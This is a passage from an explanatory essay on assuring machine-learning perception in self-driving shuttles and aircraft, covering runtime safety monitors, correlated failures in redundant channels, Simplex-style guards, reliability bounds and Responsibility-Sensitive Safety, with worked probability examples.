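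Waiting for six flagged images in a row delays braking by half a second, in which a shuttle at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres. If someone steps off the kerb ten metres ahead, the shuttle covers two-thirds of the distance before it starts to brake. Requiring six in a row can also make the monitor miss more failures. If it flags each bad image with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, it flags six particular images in a row only 74 per cent of the time. If the pedestrian appears late, there may not be time to flag another six.

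The gain is also much smaller if false alarms come in clusters, as they probably do. Low sun, a wet lens or an unusual building can keep triggering the monitor for as long as it affects the image. If the 1,800 alarms an hour came in 30-second episodes, there would be six episodes an hour, each far longer than the half-second test. The shuttle would then make 600 needless stops in 100 hours instead of one.

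### Does a monitor have to catch everything?

The 99.99 per cent standard is arguably wrong, because it requires a single monitor to close the whole gap. A monitor that prevents half of the collisions is worth having if it doesn't cause too many problems, and other safeguards can deal with the rest. Engineers therefore need to know how much risk the monitor removes and what problems it causes.

The four researchers behind the 54-scenario experiment proposed measures for this. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give each outcome a safety score and a mission score, which describe how safe the system remains and how well it does its job. Averaged over the situations in the operational design domain:

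safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor

availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. In the simplest version, every wrong answer that gets through counts as equally dangerous. The runway study used this version and reported a safety gain of 0.097, a residual hazard of 0.105 and an availability cost of 0.311 for the three monitors together. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability achieved so far is too low for safety-critical systems.

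More detailed scores can distinguish a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement from one in front of the vehicle. They can also include the harm a monitor causes, so its safety gain can be negative. Suppose a needless stop has a one in a million chance of causing a dangerous collision from behind. One needless stop every 100 hours would then cause 10⁻⁸ such collisions per hour, the shuttle's entire target. A gentler response to alarms, like the reduced speed in the scheme by Vardal and colleagues, would make false alarms less harmful but might not prevent a collision with somebody close to the vehicle.

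An assurance case that takes credit for partial coverage also has to justify the figure. Modest claims are fairly easy to test. If a monitor catches about half of several hundred representative failures, its true coverage is probably close to half. To show coverage of 99.99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to catch 30,000 dangerous failures without missing one. The shuttle's detector produces one such failure in 10,000 hours, so collecting them on the road would take 300 million hours, as long as testing the shuttle's target directly. Coverage also depends on the detector it monitors, so retraining that detector would restart the count.

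Engineers can produce failures much faster by corrupting images, but the measured detection rate then depends on the corruption they choose. In the runway study, the same out-of-distribution monitor caught all the errors under heavy noise but 16 per cent of those under moderate frosted-glass blur.

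## Does redundancy multiply the reliability?

Instead of an out-of-distribution monitor, engineers can add a second channel, meaning another system that does the same job. Suppose the shuttle carries two detectors, each of which misses the pedestrian in 1 conflict out of 10,000, and brakes if either one sees somebody. It then hits a person only when both miss. If a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other no more likely, the two fail independently, and the probability that both miss is

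10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

With one conflict an hour, this exactly meets the shuttle's target. It also seems to solve the testing problem, because the fleet of 100 shuttles could confirm each detector's figure in 25 days, while confirming the target directly would take it 685 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the same multiplication and call it simplistic, because it assumes the detectors fail independently. If the two detectors always miss the same people, the probability that both miss is still 10⁻⁴, and the second detector adds nothing. Engineers call failures dependent when they coincide more often than they would by chance.

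In an example from Butler and Finelli, three programs run once a second, each fails once in a million runs, and the system fails when at least two of them are wrong. If the programs fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ for an hour of operation. Without assuming independence, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone put neural networks in vehicles. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and the Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. Reliability estimates for such designs assumed that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested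 that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

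Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests, including two in which eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. By chance alone, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

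The students had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

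Knight and Leveson were careful not to overextend their result, which concerns one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. It shows that N-version systems may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

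In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests were written by models from several companies, in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

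Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures in the million tests from 387 to 131. That is about a threefold improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once. About two-thirds of all possible trios had no failures. For a trio chosen in advance, a million tests without a failure would support a failure probability below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per input.

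### Why separate development is not enough

A year before Knight and Leveson's paper appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. They imagine all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail in situation x, so that θ measures how difficult the situation is. Let Q(x) be the probability that the situation occurs in use. A program picked at random then fails with probability

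p = Σ Q(x) · θ(x), summed over all situations.

Now pick two programs at random. In any given situation x, each fails with probability θ(x) and the choice of one has no effect on the choice of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the situations gives

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) · θ(x)².

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean. The result is therefore

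P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is zero only if every situation that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, so on average separately developed programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. A particular pair may do better or worse than the average.

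The same reasoning applies to neural networks if one imagines all the networks that different teams might train for the shuttle. Each of the two detectors misses 1 person in 10,000 overall. Suppose all the misses come from the most difficult 1 per cent of situations, such as people in dark clothing on unlit roads. In those situations, each detector misses 1 person in 100, so both miss 1 in 10,000. Since only 1 situation in 100 is of this kind, both detectors miss in one conflict out of a million, which is 100 times the target. The more narrowly the misses are concentrated, the less the second detector helps:

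| Share of situations that cause all the misses | Chance that a detector misses in those situations | Overall chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |

### Repeated looks at one scene

A single detector gets many chances to see the same pedestrian. Eckhardt and Lee's formula can treat ten successive images as ten channels if the whole scene counts as one situation. This condition is needed because Eckhardt and Lee assume that successive inputs are independent, and successive images from one camera are not.

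Suppose a detector misses people in 1 per cent of images. If all scenes were equally difficult, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the misses all came from 2 per cent of scenes, in which the detector misses half the time, the chance would be

0.02 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

If the misses came from 1 per cent of scenes where the detector always fails, the chance would stay at 1 per cent, as in the extreme case of Pai's No Entry signs.

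Further looks help more when something changes between them. As the shuttle approaches, a pedestrian appears larger and may step out of a shadow, so someone who was almost impossible to detect at 40 metres may be easy to detect at 20, although the shuttle then has less room to brake.

### Do separately trained networks make the same mistakes?

Researchers often report how strongly the errors of two networks correlate, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that both always fail together. If two channels have the same failure probability p and their failures have correlation r, then

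P(both fail) = p² + r · p · (1 − p).

With a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 100 times as frequent as independence predicts (third row of the table). The correlation must be no more than 0.0001 to keep joint failures within twice the independent figure.

Measured correlations between language models are far higher. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between models in whether they solved a problem correctly. If the shuttle's detectors had a correlation of 0.38, both would miss about 3.8 people in 100,000, and the second detector would cut collisions by a factor of less than three. *The ORCA Benchmark* concludes that models with partly different errors could be more robust together than alone, which is consistent with the shuttle calculation, since the second detector still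 reduces collisions.

Using different models helps to some extent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved without any error from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions mattered much less than changing the model.

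*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Individually accurate models shared more errors too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of it. If pedestrian detectors behaved similarly, having two would help less as both improved.

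That is a big assumption, because these results concern language models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) covers other kinds, including image classifiers. In its tests on tabular data, the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, and those of two neural networks were strongly correlated. All of these tests also measure fairly common errors. Correlation at an error rate of one in ten does not determine correlation at one in 10,000, where errors could be more or less alike. Still, none of these measurements suggests that separate training brings correlation anywhere near 0.0001.

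### When a better controller has a less effective monitor

The same problem arises when the second channel is a monitor. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls assessing the controller and monitor separately an illusory solution, because the monitor's coverage, the share of crashes it averts, depends on which failures the controller produces. For example, if a controller would cause one crash in 10,000 hours and its monitor averts 95 per cent of crashes, the vehicle should crash once in 200,000 hours. After retraining the controller, engineers would like to measure only its new crash rate and keep the 95 per cent figure, but the monitor may avert a different share of the retrained controller's crashes.

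Suppose a controller has 1,000 failures over some long period. Of these, 900 are easy for the monitor, which averts 99.9 per cent of them, and 100 are hard, of which it averts half. The developers then retrain the controller and cut the easy failures a hundredfold:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 900 | 9 |
| Hard failures | 100 | 100 |
| Total failures of the controller | 1,000 | 109 |
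| Crashes despite the monitor | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Coverage | 95% | 54% |

The controller is nine times safer, but the vehicle is only about 2 per cent safer, because nearly all its crashes came from hard failures. An engineer who applied the old coverage to the new controller's failures would expect about 5.5 crashes, roughly a ninth of the actual number. If the developers had instead halved the hard failures, the controller would have been only 5 per cent safer, but the vehicle would have had about half as many crashes. Retraining can also make the vehicle less safe. If it removed the easy failures but raised the hard ones from 100 to 110, the vehicle would crash 55 times, even though the controller failed far less often.

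Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive a car by trial and error and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The neural network did not use the lidar. The monitor compared two successive scans to estimate the position and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked if the car was too close to stop safely.

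The researchers tested each controller on 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Every trip first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. The simulator recorded the controller's actions and then replayed the trip with the monitor on. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the original crash. Otherwise, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and changed the rest of the trip, so the crash under study might never have occurred.

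These are the results for the default traffic and for twice as many vehicles, with crash rates per kilometre:

| Stage | Default: crashes without monitor | Default: coverage | Default: crashes with monitor | Double: crashes without monitor | Double: coverage | Double: crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.23 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.12 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
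| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.20 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.15 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.12 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

C5, the last controller, was the safest by itself, but the monitor averted the smallest share of its crashes. With twice as many vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 alone, but with the monitor added to each, the car with C5 crashed 18 per cent more often. The pattern was the same at the other two traffic levels, which had more pedestrians. Averaged over all four levels, the car with C5 and the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. An engineer who reused the monitor's coverage measured with C2 would have predicted 0.107.

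Training did make the car safer overall, since with the monitor C5 crashed less often than C1 at every traffic level. The monitor also improved every controller, but the set-up guaranteed that it could not make one worse. On a real road, sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the time steps in which the car was safe, or roughly 140 to 360 an hour at ten steps a second.

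The car was also far from a finished product, since even the best controller crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in default traffic. The five stages all came from one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues therefore don't claim that the effect is common in real vehicles or that their figures hold outside the simulator. But they show that it can happen, so a safety argument can't assume it won't. They advise reassessing the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component, which takes much more work than assessing them separately.

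### Combining sensors badly

The hopeful calculation also assumes that the shuttle brakes whenever either detector reports a person. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses about 2 people in 10,000, twice as many as with one detector. But a shuttle that brakes for either detector also stops for the false alarms of both. Designers therefore usually fuse the outputs into a single picture of the surroundings.

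In the Uber crash in Arizona, the changing classifications came partly from the way the car combined its cameras, radar and lidar. Its software used a priority scheme that switched between sensor systems, while the systems' own classifiers also kept changing their outputs. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's timeline, the lidar's classification changed from "other" to "vehicle" within a second, alternated between the two, and then changed three more times in the last 2.6 seconds.

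The sensors had detected the woman, but the software that combined their outputs failed, so multiplying the probabilities that each sensor would miss her would not have predicted the accident. Bloomfield and Rushby call the software's fusion method particularly poor. They note that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to assure those either.

Some designs avoid fusion by having the main system and its safety checker perceive the road separately. This helps only if neither relies on the other's perception, but several proposed checkers take the positions of other road users from the main system when they test whether a planned manoeuvre is safe. If that system has missed a pedestrian, the checker will approve a manoeuvre that would hit her.

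Bloomfield and Rushby prefer another approach, in which several perception systems maintain one model that predicts what the sensors should report next. A large prediction error is a warning. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes, for example, the system can infer that an undetected object, perhaps a white truck against clouds, is hiding the car. They claim only modest confidence for this design, which is meant to make interventions by a simpler backup rare.

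### The case for different sensors

Hardware engineers have relied on redundancy for decades, with good reason. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults occur independently in two computers that are electrically isolated and have separate casings and power supplies. The same assumption doesn't hold for design faults, because every copy has them. Defenders of redundant perception hope to get closer to independent failures by using sensors that rely on different physical principles. For example, a camera needs light from the scene, whereas radar emits radio waves and works in the dark.

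Theory supports them up to a point. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to channels developed by different methods, and shows that such diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely. If a(x) and b(x) are the probabilities that the camera and the radar miss a pedestrian in situation x, then

P(both miss) = mean of a × mean of b + covariance of a and b.

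The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be difficult for both sensors. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so sensors with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each sensor's misses all come from the 1 per cent of situations that are hardest for that sensor. If these situations never overlap, the two sensors never miss together. If they overlap only as often as expected by chance, both miss once in 100 million conflicts. If a tenth of the camera's hard situations are also hard for the radar, both miss once in 10 million, which is ten times the rate the shuttle's target allows. To meet the target, engineers would therefore have to show that no more than 1 per cent of the camera's hard situations are also hard for the radar.

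Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases a safety argument on this kind of redundancy. One subsystem uses only cameras and another uses radar and lidar, and each builds its own model of the surroundings. The company argues that it can validate the two separately, with far less driving than testing the complete system would take.

Such an argument does not need perfect independence. If engineers could show that joint misses are at most ten times as frequent as they would be under independence, two detectors that each miss 1 person in 32,000 would meet the shuttle's target. Testing each detector would take about 96,000 conflicts, or 80 days for the fleet. But the factor of ten is hard to justify. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, failures overall coincided about ten times as often as independence predicted, but for the pair from Virginia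 and California they coincided about 150 times as often.

Using sensors that work on different physical principles does not ensure that they fail independently, because they still share some problems. A parked van can hide a pedestrian from the camera, radar and lidar alike. Bloomfield and Rushby add that some events are hard to interpret, and mention an accident in which a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi. They doubt that any test set would have included this, and think that such cases do not become negligible as engineers deal with more of them.

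Testing each channel separately can't reveal the overlap either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A test of 100 years would probably contain no joint failure, so engineers might conclude that the programs were independent and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the system's actual rate is about 10⁻⁷.

None of the studies of shared errors compares a camera with a radar or lidar, the comparison Mobileye's argument depends on. Terrosi and colleagues come closest, since their monitor used a different sensor and no machine learning. But they measured only how often it failed when the controller had failed, not how often it would have failed otherwise. A monitor can miss a quarter of all hazards because it isn't very good, even if its failures are independent of the controller's. The evidence of dependence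 is that coverage changed with the controller while the monitor stayed the same.

Developers could collect more road data on how often sensors fail together. If the camera sees a pedestrian and the radar doesn't, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. If both miss her, they agree, and the log looks normal. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments for the same weakness, because the researchers had accepted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed. To count shared misses, a developer would need an independent record of who was actually there.

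Such a record could support a modest claim. If the radar caught all of 300 people whom the camera had missed, that would give 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses. If the camera misses 1 person in 10,000, this would support a claim that both sensors miss the same person less than once in a million times. The 100 shuttles would have to run for almost seven years to collect 300 camera misses, and the resulting bound would still be 100 times the target.

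## Can a simple, conventionally assured guard carry the safety case?

Two fallible detectors share failures that engineers cannot measure well enough. The problem would be much smaller if one channel were simple enough for conventional methods to show that it has no faults. The learned detector could then stay opaque, because a shuttle can be safe even if it contains an unreliable network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI".

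### The Simplex architecture

Many designs of this kind build on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. When a monitor detects that the system is about to become unsafe, a switch passes control to a trusted fallback that is simple enough for engineers to verify. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes a similar arrangement, called "runtime assurance". Bloomfield and Rushby note that its 2017 edition endorses conventionally engineered guards for unmanned aircraft.

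The switch has to act while the fallback can still succeed. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition as a set of safe states. The system must start in the set, and in every state in the set the fallback must have at least one action that keeps the system there. A shuttle travelling at 30 mph one metre from a wall is already outside the set, even though it hasn't hit anything, because the fallback can no longer prevent a collision.

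The shuttle's fallback is emergency braking. If the brakes respond t seconds after the guard detects an obstacle, and then slow the shuttle at a rate a, stopping from speed v takes a distance of

v · t + v² / (2a).

A shuttle travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) needs 22 metres to stop, given a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared. If the guard braked only when the obstacle was 20 metres away, the shuttle would hit it at about 10 mph. If the engineers chose 40 metres for extra margin, the guard would brake for many obstacles that the learned controller was about to steer around.

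Some conflicts begin inside the switching boundary. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb ten metres ahead, a shuttle with a faultless guard still hits her at about 25 mph. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at 19 mph or less.

### A bound that does not need independent failures

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to combine an unreliable primary system with a simple guard without estimating how often they fail together. Their basic case is a system that either channel can bring to a safe state. Let p be the probability that the primary fails on a demand, and let g be the probability that the guard contains any fault that could make it fail. Then

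P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(primary fails and guard has a fault) = p · g.

The inequality holds because a guard without faults never fails, so both channels can fail together only if the guard has a fault. The probability that the guard has a fault can be multiplied by p because a fault is a permanent property of the guard. If an assessor already knows p, learning that the guard has a fault does not change the chance that the primary will fail on the next demand. Failures, however, are events on particular demands and can share a cause, as when two detectors both fail because the road is dark.

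Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, derive the same bound for failure rates per hour. A guard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of at least 1,000. The bound is pessimistic, perhaps severely so, because they assume that a faulty guard never works. A faulty guard would probably still work most of the times the primary fails.

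If the primary fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the guard has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, the system fails on at most one demand in a million:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶.

With one conflict an hour, that is still 100 times the shuttle's target. To meet the target with the same detector, the engineers would have to be 99.99 per cent confident that the guard has no fault. Alternatively, 99.9 per cent confidence would be enough if they could show that the detector misses only 1 person in 100,000, which would take the fleet 250 days of failure-free testing.

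### Is 99.99 per cent confidence plausible?

The lowest defect density Ladkin knew of was 0.04 per thousand lines of code. At that density, a program would have to be no longer than two or three lines to have a 99.99 per cent chance of containing no defects. If only one defect in 100 were dangerous, a program of about 250 lines would have the same chance of containing no dangerous defects. A guard that compares one radar distance with a threshold might be that short, but it would also depend on the radar's own software.

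Burns and Littlewood consider a chance of imperfection below 10⁻³, and possibly below 10⁻⁴, a reasonable claim for a simple channel. But they consider only whether programs meet their deadlines, and they assume that the deadlines are correct. They also give an example of a published and widely used proof that was wrong. In 1994, researchers published a proof about message timing on the CAN bus, a communication link used in cars, and manufacturers relied on it to verify systems in at least 20 million vehicles. In 2007, other researchers found a flaw that could make its results unsafe, although Burns and Littlewood conclude that it would not have caused missed deadlines.

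Nobody knows the true values of p and g either. An assessor has to estimate both, and multiplying the estimates can be too optimistic if the same mistake would make both of them worse. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the hazard analysis is sound. If it is, the primary fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the guard has a 1 per cent chance of a fault. If the analysis has overlooked something, the primary fails on 1 demand in 100 and the guard certainly has a fault. The assessor's average estimates are then about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the primary and 2 per cent for the guard, which multiply to 4 × 10⁻⁶. But averaging the bound itself over the two possibilities gives

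0.99 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 + 0.01 × 10⁻² × 1 ≈ 10⁻⁴,

which is 25 times as high, and no better than the primary alone was supposed to be.

Burns and Littlewood argue that the two estimates can be independent for deadlines, because engineers can measure the timing of one channel and calculate the timing of the other without shared assumptions. This is harder to argue for a shuttle whose detector and guard both depend on one hazard analysis. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax a different part of the argument by allowing the guard to be "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference.

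### An aircraft that must stay inside a fence

The approach works best when the guard has to check only a simple condition. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a learned controller flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace, a "geofence". A conventional navigation system determines the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave the geofence.

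The engineers can calculate the switching boundary from the aircraft's performance. Suppose it flies straight at the fence at 20 metres per second, and its fallback turns it away at a bank angle of 30 degrees, with a turn radius of about 71 metres. If switching takes one second and the position may be wrong by 5 metres, the guard must act at least 96 metres before the fence. A wind of 10 metres per second towards the fence increases the distance to about 170 metres, so the engineers also have to decide how strong a wind to allow for.

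The guard does not need to diagnose the learned controller's errors. If the controller heads for the boundary of its airspace once in 1,000 hours, and the engineers are 99 per cent confident in the guard, the aircraft leaves the airspace at most about once in 100,000 hours. Tests can support the controller's figure in 3,000 hours. Confidence in the guard depends on a few formulas and a navigation receiver, which conventional methods can assure. However, a GPS jammer like the one in Ladkin's example could leave the guard with a wrong position. The claim also covers only escapes from the airspace, so somebody has to keep other aircraft out of it.

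Guarding is harder when the learned component supplies the measurements. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and whether it is pointing the right way. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. A monitor inspired by ASTM F3269 can switch to a fallback such as dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

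Some of the monitor's rules check the network's output over time. One raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds. Another checks that the estimated distance from the centre line stays within a set limit. To choose that limit, He and colleagues simulated runs from many starting positions. Almost none stayed within 30 feet of the centre line, around half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. A tight limit would therefore trigger alarms constantly, while a loose one might let the aircraft leave the runway.

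These rules can miss an error if the network supplies the distance. If dirt on the lens made the network report that the aircraft was on the centre line while the aircraft drifted towards the grass, a check on the reported distance would find nothing wrong. The architecture can also take data from redundant sensors. Satellite navigation could provide an independent check because a runway's position is known in advance, but a pedestrian's position could not be checked this way.

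### Where does the guard get its picture of the road?

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a self-driving system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses that model to decide what to do. Conventional software can check the actions thoroughly, but its checks are only as good as the model. They compare eight designs:

| Design | Is it assured? | By what? |
|---|---|---|
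| 1. Learned perception and action, with no guard | No | Nothing |
| 2. The same, with a conventional backup guard that has its own simple sensing | Yes | The backup guard |
| 3. A conventional action guard that uses the primary's model | No | Nothing, because errors in the model also mislead the guard |
| 4. A conventional backup guard and an action guard that uses the primary's model | Yes | The backup guard |
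| 5. An action guard with its own, different learned perception | No | Nothing, because neither model is assured |
| 6. Different learned perception systems that build one model for the primary and its action guard | Weakly | An argument from diversity |
| 7. The same, with a conventional backup guard | Yes | The backup guard |
| 8. The same, with several backup guards for different driving conditions | Yes | The backup guards and the detector that selects the right one |

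Every design Bloomfield and Rushby consider assured has a backup guard that needs no machine learning to perceive its surroundings. The other parts are there to reduce how often the guard has to intervene. For a car, they add that the guard's coverage and the acceptability of its interventions need careful justification.

Limited coverage also undermines Littlewood and Rushby's bound. A radar guard may have flawless code but be unable to distinguish a person from the parked van beside her. Since it will certainly fail on some demands, g is 1, and the bound is no better than the primary's failure probability. Engineers could instead claim that the guard is fault-free only for the conflicts it can handle, and count the others separately. If the guard cannot handle 1 per cent of conflicts, and the primary misses 1 person in 10,000 in those as well, those conflicts add 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability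 per conflict, which is 100 times the target. If the same situations are hard for both the guard and the primary, those conflicts could add as much as 10⁻⁴.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules for an action guard are probably Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017. RSS defines safe distances mathematically and requires the car to respond properly when a distance becomes too short. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

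d = v · r + ½ · a · r² + (v + a · r)² / (2b) − u² / (2B).

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, and r is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that, while reacting, the rear car accelerates at no more than a, that it then brakes at b or harder, and that the front car brakes no harder than B. If d is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose the shuttle follows a car, both at 30 mph, with a reaction time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then about 22 metres. At that distance, the shuttle can stop behind the car even if the shuttle was speeding up when the car began to brake hard. RSS has similar rules for sideways distances, right of way and places where a parked vehicle might hide a pedestrian.

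Engineers can prove that a car that follows such rules avoids certain collisions, as long as other road users stay within the assumed limits and the car knows where they are. If perception places the car ahead at 25 metres when it is at 18, the check passes although the shuttle is too close. Like other checkers that rely on the main system's perception, RSS cannot protect anyone that system has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby's other examples are a "Safety Force Field", which avoids creating unsafe situations, and REDriver, which checks planned routes against Chinese traffic law.

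RSS is still useful because a learned controller can make a bad decision even when its perception of the road is correct. The rules can catch those mistakes, but engineers still have to show that the perception is reliable.

### Detecting obstacles by geometry

A backup guard doesn't have to recognise pedestrians if it can detect that something is in the way. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by Bansal and several of the same colleagues, uses a conventional program that groups nearby lidar points into objects. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

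y ≥ k · x + c,

where k and c depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Taller obstacles are detectable from further away, so the formula also determines how fast the vehicle can safely travel.

Suppose k is 0.03 and c is 0.3 metres. With the shuttle's braking figures from above, this gives:

| Height of obstacle | Distance at which detection is certain | Highest speed from which the shuttle can stop |
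|---|---|---|
| 1.2 metres | 30 metres | 35 mph |
| 0.9 metres | 20 metres | 28 mph |
| 0.6 metres | 10 metres | 19 mph |
| 0.3 metres | 0 metres | None |

The smallest obstacle that the shuttle must never hit therefore sets its speed limit. At 30 mph, the guarantee would cover most adults but not a small child. It would not cover someone lying in the road whose body rises only 0.3 metres above the surface, whatever the shuttle's speed.

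Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and it cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the vehicle's lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces needless stops by letting the guard use the learned system's lane detection. The guard brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's lane, eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. It can also send an obstacle's position to the learned planner, so the planner can try to find a safe route before the guard takes over.

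Bansal and colleagues let the guard use a network's output only if that output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. They prove that, under this condition, a failure of the obstacle detector alone is harmless. They also argue that a vehicle needs correct lane detection anyway to avoid drifting into oncoming traffic, just as it needs working brakes.

They tested the design in the CARLA simulator with a parked obstacle that the learned system had missed, running each configuration ten times:

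| System | Obstacle in the vehicle's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No system hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane. The learned system without a guard finished that route in 10.5 seconds, compared with about 15 for the guarded vehicles, partly because it exceeded the speed at which the guarantee applies. When the obstacle was in their own lane, both guarded vehicles stopped and never finished the route. Testing feedback to the planner required a different simulator, where vehicles got past an obstacle in their own lane in 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both forms of communication in one vehicle.

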